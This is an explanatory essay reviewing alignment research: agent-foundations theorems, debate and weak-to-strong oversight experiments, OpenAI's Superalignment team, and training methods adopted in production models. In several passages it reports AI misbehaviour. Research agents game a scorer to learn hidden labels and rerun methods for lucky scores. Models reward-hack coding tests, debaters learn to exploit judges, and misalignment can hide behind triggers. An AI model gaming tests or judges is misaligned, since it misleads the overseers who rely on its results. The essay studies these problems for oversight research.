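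The principle holds in only one direction, and *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why the reverse can't also hold. Under a two-way principle, the sentence "This sentence's probability is below 1" would have a probability below 1 exactly when its probability was equal to 1. The one-way version avoids this contradiction because the reasoner can be wrong about its own probabilities by an infinitely small amount.

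The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to calculate it. The reasoner's knowledge of itself is also limited, because being certain of the reflection principle as a general rule would lead to a contradiction.

MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem when it released *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Yudkowsky went further and called it "a possible fundamental triumph" over that theorem and several related limits. None of the other results came as close to being declared a breakthrough, but his claim was about a problem in logic. He added that the Löb problem was still unsolved, and that solving it would take a computable version and a worked example of an AI modifying itself.

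The mathematician John Baez soon wrote about the draft, and a reader noticed that the main theorem as printed was trivial because a mark was missing from the statement. The proof did establish the stronger result. Another reader showed that coherent probabilities aren't enough for good decisions. Suppose G now says that its own probability is below 10%, which makes its probability 10%. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5. Option A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. But an agent that is practically certain it will choose B can believe almost anything about what would happen if it chose A. If it believes that G would probably be true in that case, it values A at less than 5 and picks B, without ever contradicting itself.

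### Programs that prove things about each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The usual conclusion is that rational players who meet only once will both defect.

The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, and two copies would then cooperate safely. But adding a comment to one copy would make both defect, even though comments don't affect how a program runs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz and colleagues looked for programs that can cooperate without identical code and that no opponent can exploit.

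Their simplest example is FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot meets FairBot, each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's, and it isn't obvious that either will find one. Löb's theorem settles the question. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". The theorem says:

if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

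Löb showed that a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. This is surprising, because the if-then statement sounds harmless. The same result stops an AI from proving that its own mathematics is sound, but here it helps.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument has three steps:

1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this from FairBot's code, so it proves □P → P.
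2. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
3. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

It also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of B, which makes the first cooperate, and a proof of A, which makes the second cooperate. The system therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and Löb's theorem gives "A and B". Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer. If the system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

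FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely defect. To fix this, Christiano devised PrudentBot, which also looks for a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The group defended exploiting unconditional cooperators with a joke about the common cold. A cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to repay the favour by infecting other people.

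PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, and there may be no useful definition of "best" that any program meets. If two programs of this type behave differently, someone can write a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

Nobody involved seems to have called the result a turning point for alignment. Patrick LaVictoire, who wrote much of the paper, called its setting "a toy universe" in *Robust Cooperation* (2014), MIRI's history of the work. He compared it to Robert Axelrod's tournaments, which had shown how cooperation can benefit players who meet repeatedly. The paper itself points out that the programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations, and that the theorems show only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

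### Prices for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies every mathematical truth. A reasoner that follows this rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't done the calculation. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners that need time to work out such facts.

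"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 40%. Traders buy and sell at prices that change from day to day, while a separate process slowly publishes proofs. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible profits grow without limit, counting every outcome that the published proofs haven't yet ruled out.

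The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its strategy on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The main theorem is that, for any process that publishes proofs, a computer can calculate prices that meet this criterion.

One of the paper's traders shows how the criterion forces beliefs into line. It compares the price of a statement φ with the price of "not not φ", which means the same thing. It buys the cheaper one and sells the dearer one, in amounts equal to the difference in price. Suppose the prices are 40 and 70 cents:

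| Trade | Price | Shares | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy φ | $0.40 | 0.3 | −$0.12 |
| Sell "not not φ" | $0.70 | 0.3 | +$0.21 |
| Total | | | +$0.09 |

The two shares always pay the same amount, so the trader owes on one whatever it later receives on the other, and it keeps the 9 cents, which is the square of the price difference (0.3²). If the difference stayed at 30 cents, the trader would make 9 cents every day forever without risk. No trader can do that in a market that meets the criterion, so the squared differences must have a finite sum, which means the two prices converge.

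Other traders look for other mistakes. If the market keeps charging 20 cents for claims that a particular distant digit of π is a 7, a trader can profit by selling them, since only about a tenth of such claims are true. The prices therefore settle near 10 cents unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

Self-referential statements could have broken the scheme. One example is a statement that is true only if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change, so there must be a price between those at which the trader buys and sells where it does neither. As in Christiano's solution, the paradox disappears once nobody can act on a probability with infinite precision.

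The researchers listed 17 properties people had wanted in such a reasoner. They designed their method to have two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. They called the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and knew that it wastes computing power, has no way to select the questions worth working on, and may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities.

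MIRI's publicity was only a little bolder and did not declare a turning point. *New paper* (2016) described the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)". *MIRI October 2016 Newsletter*, which the Future of Life Institute carried, called the paper "our big announcement this month". Andrew Critch, a co-author of the paper, gave a conference talk titled *Logical induction: progress in AI alignment*.

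### Later use

Logical induction supplied part of what Yudkowsky had said was missing in 2013. Its probabilities are computable, and the reasoner learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs and comes to trust its future ones. But nobody had yet used it to work through the case that motivated the earlier research, an AI that safely rewrites itself. The same newsletter listed four follow-up posts from a research forum, on questions such as whether these reasoners trust the beliefs they will eventually settle on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a shorter account by the same team.

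The cooperation result has the clearest record of later work. FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources and used it to show that bounded programs can cooperate too. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version in 2019. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) continued this work, and it cites a tournament for a variant of FairBot and a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell on designing institutions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025) repeated the FairBot proof in an appendix to explain how programs that read each other can reach a stable agreement.

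By the levels of follow-through set out earlier, this counts as extension by others, over more than a decade. Using the theorems in a built system would require a way to prove how that system will behave, which the theorems take for granted. This is possible for FairBot because its code is short and its behaviour can be proved from the code. Nobody knows how to prove that a neural network will cooperate from its billions of weights, even though anyone who has the weights can read them.

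In November 2018, MIRI announced that it had started new lines of research alongside agent foundations and would keep most of their results private by default. In December 2020, it reported that progress on this newer research had been slow and that its leaders were looking for other approaches. The 2020 statement was about the newer research, not the theorems, but it shows that MIRI's leaders had been placing their greatest hopes elsewhere. The privacy policy makes the public record less complete, although MIRI had no AI products in which to use its results.

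### The present dispute

Richard Ngo, who had previously worked at DeepMind, discussed the value of this work in a 2026 retrospective on the field. He thinks the cooperation result contains deep insights, but grants that nobody has built on it in a way that makes their depth obvious. He also reports that a logic professor considered the 2013 truth result groundbreaking and thought it belonged in every logic textbook. That is high praise, but it is second-hand and concerns the result's value to logic, not to alignment.

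Ngo's case for the field doesn't depend much on those theorems. A commenter on the retrospective objected that intelligence is probably too complicated to describe with theories like those in physics unless they make wildly unrealistic assumptions, and that studying human intelligence seemed more relevant. Ngo replied that people who don't understand a subject can't easily tell whether it is really messy or only looks that way. Motion looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, as did life before Darwin and computation before Turing, and in each case someone found a theory so simple that hardly anyone had imagined it could exist.

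The historical argument shows that a field looking messy is weak evidence against a simple theory of it, but not that such a theory is likely, since the examples are all successes picked out afterwards. Ngo accepts that some fields have never become simple. Another commenter argued that theory often has to wait for engineering, and pointed out that steam engines came a century before thermodynamics. Someone else answered that James Watt's engine relied on Joseph Black's research into heat, so theory and practice had helped each other. If AI is similar, the theorems may have come too early, before there were capable systems to learn from.

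Slepnev, whose cooperation result Ngo was praising, was among the doubters and saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI that companies are building now. He called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and loved doing it, but disliked overselling it. His doubts deserve some weight because he knows the work well and has reason to think highly of it. Ngo now works in agent foundations, which gives him a stake in defending it, but he dismissed the field for five years before joining it.

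Slepnev and Ngo may not disagree much about the record so far, since Slepnev was talking about today's systems and Ngo is hoping for a theory that doesn't exist yet. Another reason Ngo favours this kind of research is the claim in *What just happened?* (2026) that more practical alignment work sped up AI capabilities.

The lack of applications could reflect how few people have tried to find them. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 and gave OpenAI $30 million. A small field will produce fewer applications even if its ideas are good, so their absence is weaker evidence against the ideas here than it would be for sparse autoencoders, which large companies tested intensively. But funding doesn't explain everything, because the papers were free to read and AI companies had enough money and mathematicians to pursue the ideas if they had seen a use for them.

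### How long to wait for a theorem

It took two or three years to find out that contrast-consistent search didn't do what people had hoped. Judging a theorem takes longer, because tests can't overturn a correct proof and someone may find a use for it decades later. A commenter on Ngo's retrospective gave the example of Gabriel Sudan, whose 1927 result on computable functions went unrecognised until 1979.

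MIRI could not wait fifty years for a theory, as mathematicians can, because it wanted to understand highly advanced AI systems before anyone built them. A theory completed after those systems are in use might still be good mathematics, but it would be too late for MIRI's purpose.

Ten years therefore seems long enough to judge whether a theorem has been put to a particular use in alignment. Logical induction has now had ten years and the other two results more than twelve, and none of them has directly shaped the methods developers are known to use on current models. Ngo's larger hope could still be realized, because a later theory could draw on these results even if nobody ever runs FairBot or a logical inductor. For the next theorem of this kind, it is better to forecast theoretical follow-up and practical use separately, since ten years of evidence suggests that other theorists will extend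 it but developers won't use it.

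## What became of plans to supervise AI stronger than its supervisors?

These plans led to years of research and some encouraging experiments, but nobody has yet shown that any of them works when the supervisors can't check the answers. MIRI's theorists had hoped to prove in advance how a capable system would behave. Other researchers kept the usual approach of training models on feedback and looked for ways to get more out of feedback from judges weaker than the model.

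People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one. But *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) also discusses a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The judge would miss an error on one of those pages, and rewarding the flawed proof would teach the model to be convincing instead of correct. Researchers can use AI to help the judge, which they call scalable oversight, or they can accept flawed feedback and try to get the model to generalise beyond it.

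### The debate game

Irving and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, proposed to help the human judge by having two AI systems debate. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system only for winning. The plan relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

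Suppose two debaters are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's answer.

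The hope that debate would work with much stronger systems came from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. A fast but limited judge can solve only easy problems on its own. If a powerful system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Each further round of argument and reply lets the judge settle harder problems. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play and enough rounds, a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

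One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
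| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge only has to check that the splits add up and that 15 isn't prime. For a billion numbers, about 30 halvings would be enough.

The example also shows a weakness, because Bob has to know the true count for each half. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) acknowledged that the original theory could require an impossible amount of computing from the honest side. It presented debates in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount, even if the dishonest side has vastly more. In 2020, researchers described another difficulty, the obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find. Later versions of debate try to limit this problem, but it still matters for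 *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe.

### Tests with judges

The 2018 paper included one small experiment. The judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels the debaters chose. Accuracy with debaters fell to 74.4% if the dishonest one didn't have to commit to a wrong digit in advance. The debaters also couldn't lie about what a pixel showed, unlike debaters who use language.

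Experiments in language usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In the early studies, the debaters or adviser could read a story that the judge couldn't, and debate did better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. But researchers made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Debate's advantage also came partly from debaters quoting the hidden story, and shrank when judges could read everything.

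In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed both advantages. Their judges were AI models that saw the whole problem, and the adviser argued only for its own answer. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. These results support the use of AI critics more than they support the 2018 theory, which relies heavily on the later rounds.

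In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would have scored 50%. People who heard from a single adviser instead didn't improve. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

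People also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Rewriting one side's speeches with devices such as jargon, padding or logical fallacies moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure probably overstates the effect of an average rewrite. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways the judge.

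Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They cite another study from the same year as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Over eight years, many groups have replicated and extended the research on debate, but its central claim holds only under some conditions.

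### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The company acknowledged that it had no solution and needed "scientific and technical breakthroughs". It was promising a future breakthrough, and people soon bet on that promise in prediction markets.

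The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on a huge scale to align more capable systems. The team would first have to align this researcher, and planned to do so by studying how models generalise from supervision, searching for hidden problems, checking whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately misaligned, and using AI to help people evaluate AI.

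In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI and the company dissolved the team, ten months into the four years. Fortune (2024) reported that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power. One of them said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

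The team's main publication was a December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalisation. The team's researchers also contributed to three papers that came out after it had closed. These covered sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, a model that criticises code to help human raters find errors, and training models to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The code-criticising model did help raters, though it sometimes invented problems. The end of the programme is poor evidence against its technical ideas, since the team had neither the time nor, by these accounts, the resources that OpenAI had promised.

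### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small model supervise a large one, as a substitute for people supervising superhuman AI, which didn't exist. Collin Burns, who led the paper, had also led the work on contrast-consistent search (CCS), and the hope behind the two was similar. If the large model already represents the right answers, its supervisor only has to get it to give them, not teach them.

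The experiment has three steps. The researchers train a weak model on correct labels and have it label new examples, including some that it gets wrong. They train a strong model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done, which they call the ceiling. They then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

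A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not reduce the strong model's performance.

One of their tests used pictures. The supervisor, an old image-recognition network called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. A probe on the activations of a much better network reached 64.2% when the researchers trained it on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when they used correct ones. The PGR is therefore

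(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42.

A smaller network reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at about 0.58, because its ceiling was 63.7%. PGR measures the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, so a model with a high PGR may still be less accurate than one with a low PGR.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Strong models almost always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

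| Task | PGR from ordinary training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | About 0.25 with the weakest supervisor and strongest student | A confidence loss raised this to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some closer pairs | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without labels added 0.1–0.2 |

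The confidence loss encourages the strong model to trust its own judgement when it disagrees with its supervisor. Training aims at a mixture of the two verdicts:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, but the student classifies it as wrong, which counts as 0. With α = 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225. Training then pushes the student towards "wrong", despite the supervisor's label.

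On the language benchmarks, this let a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 train GPT-4 to perform almost as well as GPT-3.5. But the results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. OpenAI used such predictions to decide which of ChatGPT's replies to reward. Burns and his co-authors concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances. They called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

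They also gave two reasons why the results might be too optimistic. One is that GPT-4 had probably read human discussions of many of the tasks, so the right answers were easy to draw out, while superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. The picture test was partly a check on this, because the better network had never seen labels for such pictures.

The other reason is that a strong model trained on human text will be good at predicting human mistakes, whereas there was no particular reason for GPT-4 to be good at predicting a smaller model's mistakes. This is the same problem as ARC's human simulator. The researchers tested an extreme version by adding a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to each question, so that the student could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The DeepMind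 group's tests of CCS, published the same month, had a similar outcome when the text included Alice's opinion.

The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes therefore matters as well as the number. In another test, students did much better than their supervisor when its errors were random, but barely improved on it when they could predict the errors. Human errors often follow patterns, such as a preference for confident or flattering answers.

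### Later tests of weak-to-strong methods

Theorists later worked out when the effect should occur. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's performance and traces them mainly to how good the supervisor is and to training too long on the supervisor's labels. Burns and his co-authors had seen this overtraining in their experiments, where strong models with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the supervisors' mistakes.

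The most informative practical test came from Anthropic in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. This fits OpenAI's weak results on preferences and suggests that two years of follow-up had not produced a method that reliably did much better on this kind of task.

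The researchers then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and about $18,000 of computing, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. Leike, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote the paper, so this research continued his earlier plan for an automated alignment researcher, but on a narrower problem.

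One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used a CCS probe to decide which of the weak model's labels to trust. The probe can't tell which side means "true", so the agents chose the side that agreed with the weak labels more often. Most researchers had given up on CCS for its original purpose more than two years earlier.

The high scores should be discounted somewhat. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they used this to cheat. An agent could change its answer to one test question and learn the correct label from whether its score went up. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the weak model and relied on the most common answer, because it was usually right. The researchers disqualified the cheats they found, but repeated scoring can also inflate the results of honest methods.

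Tests on new tasks better show how useful the methods are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods in a setting closer to real use, training Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system. The score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only a simple version, so the method might still work at that scale.

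### Ten measurable failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published the study of ten alignment failures described earlier, in which agents working on small open models beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison is not fully direct, because the researchers submitted written ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The 30 human ideas also covered only seven of the ten failures. For three of those seven, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check for a significant drop in the model's general abilities. That check could miss a drop of about ten points, and instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases.

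The result is still impressive. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that didn't. The study suggests that AI can now do much of the trial and error in alignment research when a benchmark defines success.

A smaller experiment came closer to supervising a stronger system. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before most of that model's alignment training. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its best attempt, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

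### Failures without a benchmark

In the August study, improvements carried over to new tests when the agents had optimised several different benchmarks, but not when they had optimised only one. A varied set of tests for deception can therefore lead to methods that reduce deception in situations the tests didn't cover.

This is much weaker evidence about types of failure that nobody has thought to test, or that people can't recognise when they see them. The agents need a score to optimise, which rules out problems such as eliciting latent knowledge. Weak-to-strong research has the same limitation, because calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) requires a ceiling, and finding the ceiling requires correct labels. If people can't tell which answers are correct, they can't calculate the PGR of a method that is supposed to work without correct labels.

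Anthropic hopes to get round this by finding weak-to-strong methods on tasks with known answers, then using them to train agents to judge work that has no simple score. The methods would have to transfer to tasks where nobody can check whether they still work, and so far they have transferred unevenly even between mathematics and coding. Researchers also test models' judgement of research proposals directly, but those tests treat experts' opinions as the right answers.

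Agents may also cheat. In the August study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, and none of the flagged attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed. On a task without a benchmark, people would have to read the agent's work to spot a misleading result, and these plans were meant to make that kind of supervision unnecessary.

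## Which alignment results reached production models?

At least five methods from alignment research have reached production models. Learning from human preferences, Constitutional AI, deliberative alignment and inoculation prompting change how developers train a model. Supervised activation probes detect misuse while a model is running. All five are less ambitious than plans for supervising superhuman AI, because they deal mainly with behaviour that people or existing AI models can already judge.

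A method counts as adopted here only if a developer has said that it used the method on a released model, whether in a paper, an announcement or a system card (the document a company publishes about a model's safety tests). Experiments on a production model do not count alone, such as Anthropic's with sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and with a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4.

| Method | First presented | First documented use | Lag |
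|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT | 4 years 7 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023, Anthropic's Claude | 3 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024, OpenAI's o1 | None |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | November 2025, Claude | Under 2 months |
| Probes as misuse monitors | 2025 | January 2026, Google's Gemini | About a year at most |

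The short lags are partly an effect of counting from publication, since companies sometimes use a method before they publish it.

### Learning from human preferences

Developers used to train agents by writing a formula that scored their behaviour, but such a formula is hard to write for something like a backflip. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the agent trained to get high scores from it. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI presented the work as a step towards safe AI because people would no longer have to write goals by hand.

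The reward model gives each clip or reply a score r and turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. This depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it. Training minimises −ln of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice, so the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. If the gap were 3 instead of 1, the loss when the person chooses A would fall to 0.05.

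For language models, developers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its earlier behaviour:

reward = r(reply) − β ln[π(reply) / π₀(reply)]

Here π is the probability that the model now gives the reply, π₀ is that probability before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a reply that has become 100 times more likely loses 0.46 points. Without the penalty, training can produce strange replies that the reward model scores too highly.

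In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models, which were trained to follow instructions, the default in its paid API, where it had offered early versions for more than a year. But according to OpenAI's later index of its models, the company trained the versions available that January on human demonstrations and on outputs that raters had scored highly. The first model the index lists as trained against a reward model came out in November 2022, the same week as ChatGPT. If only models trained against a reward model count, the lag was 5 years 5 months.

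### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of the human judgements with AI judgements. Developers write a list of principles, which are applied in two stages of training. In the first stage, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. For example, if asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it might recommend an app, then note that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and decline. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers.

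In the second stage, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, as human choices would. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons, so the method removed human labels only for harmlessness.

Anthropic released Claude three months after the paper "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", and in May 2023 published the principles it was using. The quick adoption is unsurprising, since the method's inventors worked for the company building the product.

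### Deliberative alignment

The first two methods teach a model from examples of better and worse answers, so the model has to infer the rules behind them. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI taught the rules directly. They gave a reasoning model a request along with the relevant safety policy, and had it work through how the policy applied before answering. Another model, also given the policy, graded the results. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the best reasoning and answers, so it learned to recall the policy unaided.

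The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the grader. At this stage they hid the model's reasoning from the grader to avoid rewarding reasoning that merely looked good.

OpenAI called deliberative alignment a new training paradigm, and it was already in use when the paper appeared. The o1 system card had mentioned it about two weeks earlier, so an outsider who waited for the paper before forecasting adoption would have been too late.

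### Inoculation prompting

Reward hacking is common when models learn to write code, because a program can pass a task's test without doing the task. Fixing every flawed task takes a lot of work. With inoculation prompting, developers keep the flawed tasks but explicitly tell the model, in its training prompts, to cheat. They then deploy the model with ordinary prompts, and it cheats less than it would have after normal training.

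Anthropic credits the name "inoculation prompting" to Tan and colleagues, who studied the same idea at the same time. Anthropic's own account, from October 2025, warned that developers may find it hard to choose effective prompts in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. The following month, in a paper on reward hacking in its production training, Anthropic reported that the technique greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat. It added that it had been using the technique to train production Claude models, so use may have started before either publication.

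Researchers adopted the method before they agreed on why it works. The original theory was that a model told to cheat is still following instructions, so training doesn't teach it to disobey. In the discussion *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a member of the project instead proposes that the prompt makes the model cheat more often than the training data does, so the data no longer pushes it towards cheating. If half the training examples are cheats, a model that would normally cheat 5% of the time learns to cheat more, but one whose prompt makes it cheat 90% of the time learns to cheat less.

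There is also evidence that the method has limits. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a model trained on more realistic reward hacks became more deeply misaligned than models in the standard experiments, and none of the prompts tried gave a clean reduction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment behind triggers in the context instead of removing it, which is a natural worry for this method because it ties bad behaviour to a particular prompt.

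### Probes in Gemini

Probes are the closest of the five to contrast-consistent search, but production probes are trained on labelled examples to detect something people can define, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Researchers introduced linear probes in 2016 to study neural networks. In 2025 Anthropic proposed using them as low-compute monitors, after finding that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it uses activations the model has already calculated.

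*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes what it took to make probes work at Google. The probes worked on short prompts but missed attacks inside very long ones. Training on long prompts would have fixed this but was 22 times as expensive, because the activations for up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) don't fit in a chip's fast memory.

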